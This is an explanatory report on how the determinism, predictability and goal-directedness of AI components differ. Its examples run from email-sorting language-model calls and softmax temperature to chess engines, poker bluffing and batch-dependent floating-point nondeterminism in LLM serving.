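# Determinism, goals and predictability in AI components: three separate properties

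## What do "deterministic", "without goals" and "predictable" mean?

Engineers and commentators describe parts of AI systems as deterministic, predictable or goal-directed. An AI component is a part of a software system with an input and an output, such as a calculator function, a database query or a call to a language model. A component is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output, predictable if someone can say beforehand what it will do, and goal-directed if the results of its outputs explain why it produces them. People often assume that a "deterministic" component is also predictable and has no goals, and some engineering documents use one of these properties alone to distinguish tools from agents. Whether the properties go together depends on what the words mean, and each definition depends on details that speakers usually leave unstated.

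Suppose a company sorts its customer emails with a language model. For each email, a program sends the model a short instruction and the email's text, and the model returns "refund", "complaint" or "other". We can ask whether this component would give the same email the same label tomorrow, whether it has a goal, and whether anyone can predict which label an email will get. To answer any of these questions sensibly, we need some idea of where the label comes from.

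### How a language model produces a label

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities, a program picks one token, and the model runs again on the text with that token added. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end. A program can also use these probabilities to sort text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, judge the sentiment of a sentence by putting it into a prompt and comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. The email sorter does the same with three words.

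Softmax has one adjustable number, the temperature T. With logits u₁, u₂ and u₃ for three tokens, the probability of token i is

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ / T) / [exp(u₁ / T) + exp(u₂ / T) + exp(u₃ / T)]

Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for the money back, and the model gives "refund" a logit of 2, "complaint" 1 and "other" 0. (This example treats each label as a single token and ignores the rest of the vocabulary.) At temperature 1, the exponentials of the logits are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Lowering the temperature raises the probability of "refund" to 0.87 at T = 0.5 and above 0.9999 at T = 0.1. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software instead picks the token with the highest logit, which gives "refund" a probability of 1. This is called greedy decoding, and it involves no random draw.

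At temperature 1, the program draws a number between 0 and 1 from a pseudo-random generator. It returns "refund" if the number is below 0.67, "complaint" if it is between 0.67 and 0.91, and "other" if it is higher. In 100 draws, the program would label the kettle email "refund" about 67 times. But the generator calculates its numbers from a starting number, the seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence of draws. At any given temperature, the program therefore returns the same label every time if the seed and the logits are fixed.

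Jurafsky and Martin report that developers mostly sample in this way and avoid greedy decoding, because greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive. That is hardly a problem for a one-word label, so temperature 0 seems a natural setting for a sorter. But developers can't always set the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request to Claude Haiku 5.5, a model released in October 2026 for high-volume work, can fail with an error if it sets a temperature at all.

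The model computes the logits using its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The weights are fixed after training, so a prompt changes only the model's input and the intermediate values it computes. Sorting ten thousand emails therefore doesn't change how the model handles the next one, unless the company copies earlier emails into the prompt or the provider swaps in a new version.

A model call is one request to a model, from prompt to finished output, and it can generate much more text than the label. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, developers cannot turn off "thinking" on Claude Opus 5.5, which is the text in which the model reasons before it answers. The model scores each token using the thinking it has already written, so its scores for "refund" and "complaint" depend on text that did not exist when the call began.

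An agent loop is a program that repeatedly calls a model, carries out the actions the model chooses and feeds the results back to it. Anthropic lists the contents of such a loop as thinking, tool calls, tool results and output. The email sorter makes one call and returns one word, and other software moves the email. In a loop, the same model might look up the kettle order, read the refund rules and request a payment. The order database would then supply part of the model's input partway through the task. A claim that is true of the single call may well be false of the loop, even though the weights are identical.

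### Determinism compares runs

A component is deterministic, relative to a list of inputs, if any two runs that agree on everything in the list give the same output. The definition compares runs, so it doesn't apply to a single run. Two runs that agree on the list but give different outputs show that the component isn't deterministic. Testing can't quite prove that it is, however many pairs of runs give the same output, so a guarantee has to come from knowing how the component works.

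Most disputes about whether a component is deterministic are about what is on the list of things held fixed. If the list contains the email, the instruction, the model version and the temperature, the sorter at temperature 1 is not deterministic, because its random draws differ between runs. If the list also includes the seed, the draws repeat. If it leaves out the model version, even a sorter at temperature 0 can give the same email a new label when the provider updates the model.

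Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from an AI company, has a sharper case. A server that runs a language model handles requests from many users at once. Given exactly the same set of requests, it returns exactly the same outputs. To an individual user it is nevertheless nondeterministic, because the other users' requests can affect the result and that user neither sees nor controls them. Both descriptions are correct; they use different lists. An older API reference from Anthropic warned customers that results "will not be fully deterministic" even at a temperature of 0.0, and a customer should read this as a statement about the inputs a customer can set. (Why servers behave like this is a matter of arithmetic and scheduling, and needs its own treatment.)

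Almost any program on an ordinary digital machine is deterministic if its inputs include the machine's complete state and everything that reaches it from outside. The term is therefore uninformative unless we limit what counts as an input. The narrower, useful claim is that the output repeats whenever the things a particular user can hold fixed are the same.

The philosopher Christian List makes a related point in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025). List distinguishes a micro-level description of an AI system, in terms of binary operations, from a macro-level description, in terms of what the system represents and does. A system can be deterministic at the micro level, with only one possible continuation from its full micro-state, and still be indeterministic at the macro level, because each macro-state groups together many micro-states that may continue differently. The customer with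 a short list of inputs is in much the same position as an observer who has only the macro-level description.

We also need to define "the same output". If a model reasons before it answers, two runs might word the reasoning differently but end in the same label, "refund". Only the label matters for routing emails, but the difference in wording matters to someone who wants to audit the reasoning.

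### Predictability involves an observer

A component is predictable if a specified observer, with specified knowledge and computing power, can say before the run what the output, or some property of it, will be. According to *Mind, Matter, and Freedom in Quantum Mechanics and the de Broglie-Bohm Theory* (2025), whether a physical system such as a tossed coin is deterministic depends on the laws that govern it, even if we don't know them, while its practical predictability depends on our ability to know and apply those laws.

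How well someone can predict the same component's output for the kettle email at temperature 1 depends on what they know. A support clerk who reads the email will probably guess "refund" from common sense. An engineer who has the three probabilities will also guess "refund", and will be right about two times in three. A colleague who also has the seed will be right every time.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) turns this dependence into a measure. Fix a family of predictors F with a budget b, meaning a limit on resources such as data, memory and computation. The unpredictability of a system is then the lowest average penalty that any predictor in the family can reach:

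Q = min over p̂ in F_b of E[ S(p̂, v) ]

Here p̂ is the forecast, v is the outcome, S is a rule that penalises bad forecasts, and E is the average over cases. The paper applies the measure to "validity", such as whether an answer is correct or safe, but it also works for a label. If S is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the label is "refund", 0 if not), a forecaster who always answers "fifty-fifty" scores 0.25 on the kettle email. The engineer with the probabilities averages 0.67 × 0.33, or about 0.22, which is the lowest average penalty possible without the seed; with the seed, the penalty is 0.

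A component can have a low unpredictability score and still perform badly. A sorter that got every email wrong would score zero, because a forecaster could correctly predict "wrong" each time.

Jurafsky and Martin call greedy decoding "so predictable that it is deterministic". It is deterministic under the conditions they name, an identical context and the same model. But whether it is predictable depends on what the observer knows. The highest-scoring token is obvious only to someone who already has the scores, which the clerk down the hall does not, and the standard way to get them is to run the model.

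Predictability also depends on the level of detail. Predicting the exact text of a long answer is much harder than predicting the label, and some properties are easier still to predict. Since November 2025, Anthropic has offered "structured outputs", a feature that guarantees that a response fits a format the developer has specified. If that format allows only the three labels, an observer who has never seen the email can confidently predict that the output will be one of them, but not which one.

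A prediction can be useful even if it doesn't identify the exact label. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines what an observer can infer about an AI system's decisions in a changed environment. It distinguishes weak predictability, where the observer can rule out at least one decision, from strong predictability, where the observer can rule out all but one. For the kettle email, being sure that the label will not be "other" is weak predictability. That might be enough if nobody reads the "other" folder.

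Predicting a rate over many runs is different from predicting a single run. A manager may know that about a third of all emails are classified as refunds, and staff the refund desk accordingly, without being able to predict how any particular email will be classified. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates the difference with six imaginary self-driving systems that all perform at 62.5% on average. The performance of one depends almost entirely on how winding the road is, and that of another on the fog, so a passenger who knows the route or the weather can forecast the trip quite well. Two others show no simple pattern in either feature. The average is equally predictable for all six systems, but single trips are much easier to predict for some than for others.

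The last setting is how much error the observer will tolerate. A forecast that is right 95% of the time is good enough for planning shifts but not for paying out refunds without a check. In everyday speech, people leave the tolerance vague. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) asked 20 crowdworkers what it means to feel able to predict an AI system, and one participant wrote that one usually can, "within some reason". The study divides that feeling into partly overlapping facets, including an epistemic one and an aleatory one, terms that ordinarily refer to gaps in knowledge and to chance. The feeling is worth measuring, but users can feel strongly that they can predict a system even when their forecasts are bad.

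### Goals are a matter of explanation

In this report, a component is goal-directed if its choice of outputs is well explained by the result they bring about. This is close to the usual notion of agency, which *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) summarises as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal.

The word "well" matters because any behaviour can be explained badly by goals. Abel and colleagues point out that one can describe a broken thermostat, stuck at 20 degrees, as having the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, and a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill. Inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer from behaviour what reward a system is pursuing, has the same problem, since a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. An observer therefore needs some principle beyond the behaviour itself to tell meaningful goals from empty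 ones. Abel and colleagues conclude that any such principle is an arbitrary choice of reference frame, but one can accept the need for a principle and still think that some are better than others.

List proposes that an observer should credit a system with choice-making agency only if that description explains its behaviour clearly better than a description without it. A chess computer picks the move that scores highest on some objective function, but List judges that a fixed rule taking each board position to the next, with no mention of choice, explains the machine about as well. He therefore doesn't credit it with choice-making agency, and he treats an ordinary thermostat the same way. His threshold is meant for free will, which requires more than goal-directedness, so someone interested only in goals might reasonably set a lower one. He also treats the success of a goal-based explanation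 as *evidence* that the agency is real, whereas the philosopher Daniel Dennett at times treated it as the definition. The working definition used here leaves that dispute open, so a weaker term is also useful: a component is goal-shaped if it shows goal-directed behaviour or computation, whether or not it has a goal of its own.

The plain explanation of the email sorter is that it matches the wording of an email to a label. It would be evidence of a goal if the sorter chose different labels when only their consequences had changed. The company's own goal of getting emails to the right desk is not such evidence, because a letter opener also serves its owner's goals. Suppose someone adds a line to the prompt saying that emails marked "complaint" wait a week for an answer, but leaves the definitions of the labels untouched. If borderline emails from desperate customers then start to come out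 as "refund", matching words to labels no longer explains the output very well, and the consequences of the labels begin to explain it. If the labels stay the same under this and similar changes, "without goals" is a fair description of the sorter. Researchers have formal measures that aim to replace this kind of judgement with a number.

An explanation also needs to specify the boundary of the system it explains. Abel and colleagues describe a learning system whose boundary one could draw around the whole neural network and its random-number generator, or around only the last few layers. For the email sorter, the boundary could enclose the frozen model alone, the model and its prompt, or the agent loop with access to payments. An instruction such as "keep the customer from leaving" is outside the first boundary but inside the second, so two people can agree on everything the system does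 and still disagree about whether "the AI" has a goal.

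## Does any of the three properties imply another?

Three yes-or-no properties can combine in eight ways. If one property implied another, some of these combinations would have no examples. For instance, if determinism implied predictability, no deterministic component would be unpredictable. Looking for an example of each combination is therefore a good way to find out which implications hold.

The search needs a fixed observer and a fixed list of inputs. Suppose the observer knows how the component works, sees its input and has ten minutes with pencil and paper, but has no copy of the component to run. The list includes everything a user can set or record, but not physical noise or random draws.

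| Deterministic? | Predictable? | Goal-directed? | Example | The placing assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Unit converter | Nothing unusual |
| Yes | No | No | Cryptographic hash | The observer wants the exact string |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Thermostat | A low threshold for having a goal |
| Yes | No | Yes | Fixed-depth chess engine | The observer wants the moves, not the winner |
| No | Yes | No | Total of many dice throws | A range is good enough |
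| No | No | No | Hardware random-number generator | The observer wants single bits, not their average |
| No | Yes | Yes | Randomised quicksort | Chance affects the path, and the observer wants the result |
| No | No | Yes | Poker player that randomises its moves | The observer wants single moves, not their frequency |

### The deterministic examples

A unit converter given 100 miles multiplies to get 160.93 kilometres, and the observer can calculate the same number by hand. The formula fully explains the output and stays the same whatever the user does with the number, so the explanation doesn't need to mention a goal.

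A cryptographic hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, for example, turns "hello" into 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 characters that begin 185f8db3. Every correct copy of the program gives the same string for the same text, so people use these strings to check that a downloaded file has arrived undamaged. But nobody can work through SHA-256's 64 rounds of mixing by hand in ten minutes, so the observer can predict little about the result beyond its length.

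A thermostat might switch the heating on below 19 degrees, switch it off above 21 and otherwise leave it alone. At 20 degrees, its output depends on whether the heating is already on, so that must count as an input. The thermostat is then deterministic and easy to predict. The result it brings about, a room near 20 degrees, also explains its switching quite well. Philosophers dispute whether this makes it an agent, but this row of the table requires only goal-directed behaviour.

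A fixed-depth chess engine considers the possible continuations up to a set number of moves, scores the resulting positions, and plays the move with the best guaranteed score. (The depth has to be fixed because an engine that searches for ten seconds gets further on a faster computer, and might then choose a different move.) With about 30 legal moves in each position, looking six half-moves ahead gives about 30⁶, or 729 million, continuations. Engines can skip most of these, but the observer with the pencil would still have too many left to work out the engine's move by hand, though the engine will obviously beat a beginner.

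The engine also passes a simple test for goals. If a programmer reverses the scoring so that the engine plays to lose, its moves change even though the rules of chess and the search method stay the same. List's higher threshold, which a chess computer fails, is meant for free will and doesn't apply here.

### The examples that involve chance

Nobody can reliably predict one throw of a die, but an observer can usually predict the total of 1,000 throws to within about 3%. The total averages 3,500 with a standard deviation of about 54, so it falls between 3,394 and 3,606 about 95% of the time. The observer still can't reliably predict the exact total, since even the most likely one, 3,500, comes up less than 1% of the time.

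The philosopher Patrick Suppes makes the same point about coins in *The Transcendental Character of Determinism* (1993). 1,000 flips can come out in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different sequences, yet mathematicians can prove laws about such processes that hold with probability one. Suppes calls these laws deterministic, while admitting that he is using the word more broadly than usual.

Dice and coins are random only if the list of inputs leaves out the exact motion of the hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* cites Diaconis, Holmes and Montgomery (2007), who showed that a coin behaves identically on each flip if one controls the starting conditions precisely enough.

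A hardware random-number generator turns physical noise, such as the timing of clicks in a Geiger counter, into bits. An observer can expect about half of the bits to be ones but can't predict which. A pseudo-random generator belongs in the same row as the hash, because the same seed always gives the same bits. Confusing the two kinds of generator can cost money. *From computer determinism to real world indeterminism* (2009) describes an online poker site that published its shuffling method to show that it was fair. Anyone with that method and a clock could narrow the shuffle down to about 10,000 possible sequences, then use the first five visible cards to identify the right one. That person then knew every card in the game, though the cards still looked random to the other players.

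Quicksort puts a list in order by choosing one item, the pivot, moving smaller items to its left and larger ones to its right, and then doing the same to each side. The randomised version chooses the pivot at random. To sort 3, 1, 2, it needs two comparisons if the first pivot is 2, and three if it is 1 or 3. The steps and the running time vary, but the result is always 1, 2, 3. If we count only the finished list as the output, randomised quicksort is deterministic and belongs in the same row as the thermostat.

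Reaching the same end by different routes is some evidence of a goal, though rather weak evidence in the case of quicksort. A better example is a robot lawnmower that wanders at random until its battery runs low and then homes in on its charging station. An observer can predict where it will end up without being able to predict its path across the lawn.

A good poker player bluffs, but not on a schedule that an opponent could learn. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips and the player bets 100, so that the opponent has to pay 100 for a chance at 200. Suppose also that a bluff always loses if the opponent calls, and any other bet always wins. If a fraction q of the bets are bluffs, calling earns the opponent on average

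200q − 100(1 − q)

chips. This is zero when q is 1/3. If the player bluffs more often than that, the opponent can profit by always calling, and if the player bluffs less often, the opponent can safely fold every time. A program can keep to one third by making a random draw before each bet. Its goal of winning explains both why it randomises and how often it bluffs. The observer can predict that a third of the bets will be bluffs, but not whether this one is.

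A goal does limit randomness. In *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) set three conditions for agency: a system must build a model of its world, use the model to evaluate the likely consequences of different actions, and reliably carry out the action with the highest expected utility. They say these conditions are compatible with both determinism and indeterminism, and that an agent may select its actions with some randomness. But the selection cannot be entirely random, because then nothing would connect the actions to the goal. The poker program meets this restriction because its actions depend on the strength of its cards and the size of the pot, whereas a program that chose every action by coin flip would not.

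### Exact prediction requires determinism

The dice total and randomised quicksort are "not deterministic but predictable" only because we judge determinism and predictability at different levels of detail. Chance affects the individual throws and the choice of pivots, but we predict the total or the sorted list.

A component can't be both perfectly predictable and nondeterministic at the same level of detail. Suppose two runs agree on everything the observer knows but give different outputs. The observer has no reason to make different forecasts, and one forecast can't match both outputs. So anyone who can always predict the exact output must know a list of inputs that determines it. Without such a list, the best possible success rate is the probability of the most likely output, which is one in six for a fair die.

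Predicting a calculator's output exactly requires the calculator to be deterministic, but not the universe. A world whose basic laws involve chance can still contain a calculator that always gives the same answer, because quantum randomness mostly averages out in large objects. This doesn't conflict with the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, which concludes that for finite agents predictability and determinism are "simply not logically connected at all", because the entry is about whether the laws of nature fix the whole future of the world.

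A coarser description makes dice easier to predict, but this isn't true of every system. The encyclopedia describes an idealised billiard table with a rounded obstacle in the middle. Recording every 30 seconds which quarter of the table the ball is in gives a sequence that looks highly random. Dividing the table into two-centimetre squares and recording the ball's square every tenth of a second gives a sequence that is far from random, because the ball rolls from each square into a nearby one.

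### Determinism allows prediction by running a copy

Anyone who has a copy of a deterministic component and its complete input can predict its output by running the copy, provided the run finishes before they need the answer.

In the introduction to his 1814 essay on probability, Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that meets these conditions for the entire universe (The Information Philosopher, *Laplace's Demon*). It knows every force in nature and the position of everything at one instant, and it can analyse all of this, so nothing in the past or future would be uncertain to it. Laplace did not think people were in this position, and he called the successes of astronomy only a feeble outline of such an intelligence.

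Later writers often dropped the conditions. Suppes quotes A. J. Ayer's remark that, if determinism is true, someone who knew enough about the past could predict the future. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Karl Popper went further in 1982 and defined determinism in terms of predictability. The encyclopedia reports that mathematical work in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries showed that the demon could not have enough computing power to predict a world remotely like ours if it had to live in that world.

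For physical systems, the condition of knowing the complete input usually fails. Suppes illustrates this with a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. If we write the number in binary, each step deletes the first digit after the point, so 0.1011 becomes 0.011. An observer who knows the first 20 binary digits knows the starting number to within about one part in a million. But each step deletes one of those digits, so after 20 steps the observer knows only that the number is between 0 and 1. The rule involves no chance, and two runs with exactly the same starting number always agree.

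Systems like this are chaotic. Charlotte Werndl points out that chaotic systems are deterministic by definition, since any two solutions that agree at one time agree at all later times. In *What Are the New Implications of Chaos for Unpredictability?* (2009), she distinguishes two ways a system can be unpredictable. In one, a small bundle of possible starting points spreads until it is wider than the margin of error the observer will accept. In the other, knowing that the system started in that bundle eventually makes practically no difference to the probability that it is in a particular region.

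The doubling rule shows the difference. After 15 steps, the observer with 20 digits has five left and knows the number to within 1/32. That is too imprecise for someone who wants 1% accuracy, but it is enough to tell whether the number is above or below one half. After 20 steps, the original measurement no longer helps, and the chance that the number is above one half is exactly 50%.

Growing errors are not special to chaos. If a sum of money doubles every year, so does any mistake about the starting amount, and nobody would call a savings account chaotic. Werndl looks for something more distinctive and argues that chaos can be defined by a property called mixing. Let A be the event that the system is in one region now, and B the event that it was in some region n steps ago. In a mixing system, as n grows,

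P(A and B) → P(A) × P(B)

which is the formula for independent events. Werndl concludes that for predicting any event in a chaotic system, all sufficiently distant past events are approximately irrelevant. Information about the recent past can still be very useful, which is why the failure of long-range forecasts doesn't discredit short-range ones.

Software is different because its input is a finite string of digits that can be copied exactly. The harder condition to meet is often having enough time. Suppes uses the example of the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. No algorithm can answer this correctly for every program and input, even though every step of the program is deterministic and the input is known exactly. Running a copy gives an answer only if the program stops. A program that has been running for a year might stop the next day or never.

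Suppes also denies that simulating a system counts as predicting it in the ordinary sense. He borrows Stephen Wolfram's term "computationally irreducible" for a system that no method can predict with essentially less work than running it. Someone who runs a copy of such a system on a faster computer can still get the result before the original produces it.

A rule can have shortcuts for some inputs and not for others. In *Freedom Evolves* (2003), Dennett discusses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell that is on stays on only if two or three of its neighbours are on, and a cell that is off comes on only if exactly three are. One small pattern, the glider, moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so we can predict without running the game that on an otherwise empty grid it will be 1,000 cells away along the diagonal after 4,000 steps. But people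 can also arrange patterns in Life into logic gates and build a universal computer from them. Because the halting problem applies to such a computer, no shortcut works for every starting grid.

Running a copy also answers the question for only one input at a time. Suppose someone wants to know in advance what a program will do with every possible 100-bit input. Trying all 2¹⁰⁰ of them at a billion runs per second would take about 40 trillion years. To learn anything about all of them sooner, one has to find a pattern in how the program works, and determinism doesn't guarantee that a simple one exists.

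### Goals need no chance

The thermostat and the chess engine suggest that a deterministic machine can behave in a goal-directed way. People have often thought otherwise. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) attributes this partly to the old idea of a final cause. If a future goal explains an action, a later event seems to cause an earlier one, which doesn't fit with determinism or the rest of physics.

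"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" explains purpose through negative feedback. A target-seeking torpedo detects the difference between its present course and the target, and uses that difference to correct its steering. The signal exists now, so nothing in the future has to act on the present. The paper concludes that teleology, in this sense, "is not opposed to determinism, but to non-teleology".

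The paper's other examples show that purpose is not the same as order. A clock is perfectly orderly, but the paper classifies it as purposeless because its hands aren't moving towards any final state. A roulette wheel is also purposeless, by design. The paper muddles this slightly by using "random" as another word for purposeless active behaviour, which is an odd description of a clock. But it then defines purposeless behaviour as behaviour that is not interpreted as directed to a goal, and that definition doesn't mention chance.

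Having a goal doesn't guarantee achieving it, either. If a machine that follows a moving light overcorrects, each correction can be larger than the last, so the machine swings more and more widely and misses the light. An engineer who knew only the machine's goal would wrongly predict success.

Having a goal can even be a reason to be unpredictable. Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the 1943 paper grew out of wartime work by Wiener and Bigelow on an anti-aircraft predictor, which was meant to forecast where an enemy plane would be by the time a shell arrived. A pilot who wanted to stay alive had good reason to avoid the forecast position. A goal can make a system easier to predict, as with the thermostat, or harder, as with the poker player, so having one implies neither predictability nor unpredictability.

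### Does a determined system only seem to choose?

A deeper objection to counting the chess engine as goal-directed is that the position and the program fully determine its move. The engine may list alternatives and compare them, but on this view none of them was really available, so the comparison is not a real choice.

Dennett answered this kind of objection as a compatibilist, someone who thinks that determinism and free choice can both be real. He defended compatibilism in *Elbow Room* (1984) and again in *Freedom Evolves*, where he describes two chess programs playing each other in a long series of games. He and Christopher Taylor used the same example in an article that The Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?* quotes and criticises. The programs use pseudo-random numbers to vary their play, but restarting the computer produces exactly the same series of games.

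If one program wins most of the games, the obvious explanation is that it searches better or evaluates positions better, and this explanation stays true when the whole series repeats. The search affects the result, because without it the program would play different and worse moves. The alternatives are real in the sense that the program evaluates them and would play another one if it scored higher. Taylor and Dennett argue that adding genuine chance would give the program no worthwhile new ability.

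The objector can insist that the program still could not have moved otherwise. Taylor and Dennett (2010), in *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?*, reply that this misreads "could have". They discuss J. L. Austin's example of a golfer who misses a short putt and insists that he could have holed it in exactly the same conditions. They propose testing such a claim against a range of situations very similar to the real one. If the golfer holes the putt in some of them, he could have holed it. They see no good reason to consider only situations identical to the real one in the moments before the putt.

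Chess engines show why this reading is useful. Suppose an engine misses a forced win five moves deep. If it can only search three moves ahead, it misses such wins in all similar positions, and we can fairly say that it couldn't have found this one. If it usually finds such wins but a pseudo-random number led it to search a different line this time, then it could have found this one. The engine is deterministic in both cases, but a programmer who wants to improve it needs to know which case applies.

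Jerry Fodor, reviewing Dennett's *Freedom Evolves* in the London Review of Books (*Why would Mother Nature bother*), wrote that people fear determinism makes the appearance of choice an illusion, and that Dennett's defence won't help anyone who loses sleep over it. Dennett also argues that events in a deterministic world need not be inevitable. Roughly, a system can detect a danger and avoid it even if its rules are deterministic. A critic can answer that the avoidance was itself bound to happen. *Determinism and Inevitability* (Steward, 2006) examines Dennett's argument in detail.

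That dispute matters a great deal for blame and moral responsibility, but Dennett doesn't claim that either applies to chess programs. Reason's *Pulling Our Own Strings* quotes his view that human freedom is found in only one species. Dennett's *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (1996), an essay on the fictional computer HAL, calls the chess computer Deep Blue the best candidate for the role of Garry Kasparov's responsible opponent, but says that this isn't enough for full moral responsibility. Calling a component goal-directed requires much less, and the chess example supports that description whether or not the engine is free in any deeper sense.

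Taylor and Dennett go too far when they say that pseudo-random numbers are so close to genuinely random ones that no ordinary mortal can tell the difference. The Information Philosopher objects that a fast enough computer could work out the algorithm behind such a sequence, which would make messages encrypted with it vulnerable. This hardly matters in chess, because a good move is still good if the opponent sees it coming. But a poker opponent who reconstructs the generator knows exactly when the program is bluffing, so genuine randomness would be a worthwhile ability for a poker program.

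## Is a language-model call deterministic?

A language-model call is deterministic if we hold enough things fixed. How many depends on what we mean by the call: a mathematical function, a program on one machine, a request to a busy server, or a request to a commercial service that changes over the months. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *DETENT*, a paper on a system for serving language models, put everything that can affect the output into one formula:

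y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B)

Here y is the output, x is the prompt, and s is the seed for sampling. M is the model's code and weights. D is the deployment, which consists of the serving software and its version, the type of chip, and how the work is divided among chips. T is a set of fixed settings for the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip. B is the batch state, which includes the other requests the server is processing at the same time.

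### The network on paper

Mathematically, a language model is a function from text to logits. With exact arithmetic, the logits depend only on the prompt x and the model M. Greedy decoding then gives only one possible output, provided there is a rule for breaking exact ties. With sampling, the output also depends on the seed s, but on nothing else. The common claim that a model is deterministic at temperature 0 is true of this mathematical function.

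Even here, x has to be the complete text that reaches the model, which can be longer than what the user typed. The standard template for Meta's Llama 3.2, for example, inserts a date into the prompt. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, found that when a series of tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of prompts gave different outputs on different chips that would otherwise have matched. The change of date in the prompt caused these differences, although they looked like a hardware problem.

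### One program on one machine

Computers keep a limited number of significant digits and round off the rest, so the order in which a program adds numbers can change the total. Thinking Machines gives an extreme example in the programming language Python, where 1e20 means a 1 followed by 20 zeros:

(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

A Python float holds about 16 significant digits. The exact value of 0.1 + 1e20 has 22, so Python rounds it to 1e20, and subtracting 1e20 gives 0. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel first, so the result is 0.1.

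Language models usually run in a much coarser format, BF16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. The next number after 1 in BF16 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two orders. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so adding 1 gives a total that rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1 after rounding, and adding 0.0027 gives 1 again. In FP32, which has twice as many bits, both orders give the same total.

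Adding the same numbers in the same order always gives the same result, so a program on one machine is deterministic unless something changes the order between runs.

According to a popular explanation, parallel hardware changes the order of addition from one run to the next. Language models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which divide a long sum among many cores. If the program adds each core's subtotal as soon as it arrives, the order depends on which core finishes first. Yuan and colleagues describe the order of addition as "determined by thread scheduling", and Thinking Machines quotes a passage from their paper as an example of this explanation.

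Some GPU programs do work this way, using an operation called an atomic add. But Thinking Machines points out that the forward pass, the computation that turns text into logits, typically contains no atomic adds. A kernel can instead split 100 numbers into five groups of 20, let five cores add up one group each, and then add the five subtotals in a fixed order, so the result doesn't depend on which core finishes first. Thinking Machines also multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got bitwise identical results every time. The popular explanation is therefore right about rounding but mostly wrong about what changes the order of addition.

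So if one machine handles one request at a time, its output repeats as long as x, s, M, D and T stay the same. T can change even when nobody edits a file, because some software times several kernels when it starts and keeps the fastest. Restarting such a program can therefore change its arithmetic. When Cooper and colleagues repeated a kernel search of this kind on the same GPU, it chose a different kernel for one of nine matrix shapes, because the candidates were almost equally fast and the timings were noisy.

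### A server with many users

To generate each token, the chip must read the model's weights from memory, which takes much of the time. Servers therefore group requests into batches, so that one read of the weights serves many users. The number of requests in a batch depends on how busy the server is.

Batch size affects the order of addition because kernels adapt to the amount of work. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a kernel that adds four numbers, a, b, c and d, for each request. With one request, the kernel splits the numbers between two processors, which gives (a + b) + (c + d). Four requests are enough to keep both processors busy, so each processor takes whole requests and adds the numbers from left to right, which gives ((a + b) + c) + d.

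Suppose a user sends the same request to the quiet server and the busy server. The four numbers are 1, 0.002, 0.002 and 0.003, and the kernel rounds to BF16 after every step. On the quiet server, the first pair rounds to 1 and the second comes to about 0.005, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. On the busy server, the kernel adds the small numbers to 1 one at a time, and each sum rounds back to 1, so the total is 1.

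Normally, only the size and shape of the batch affect the calculation, not the words in other users' requests. There are exceptions. Some 8-bit number formats, for example, use one scale for the whole batch, so a large value in one request changes the rounding in another. The batch state also includes the server's cache. If the beginning of a prompt is still cached, the server processes only the rest, which can group the additions differently. Sending the same prompt twice in a row can therefore produce two slightly different calculations.

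A difference in the last digit usually has no visible effect. In the earlier kettle email, "refund" had a logit of 2 and "complaint" had 1, so a rounding error of a few hundredths would leave "refund" ahead. If another email gave them logits of 1.52 and 1.50, the same error could change the label. Yuan and colleagues show a real case in which two runs of a model produced the same text up to a certain word. For that word, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the other gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.

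Once one token differs, the model continues from a different text, and the outputs diverge further. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared 350 requests run one at a time with the same requests run on a server with other traffic. The two outputs for a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but had almost no run of matching tokens after it.

Thinking Machines measured the whole effect in September 2025. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature 0, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different texts, the most common appearing 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, through Feynman's birth date, May 11, 1918. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". This near-tie split the texts into only two groups,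 so later ones must have produced most of the variety. After Thinking Machines replaced the kernels with versions that add in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

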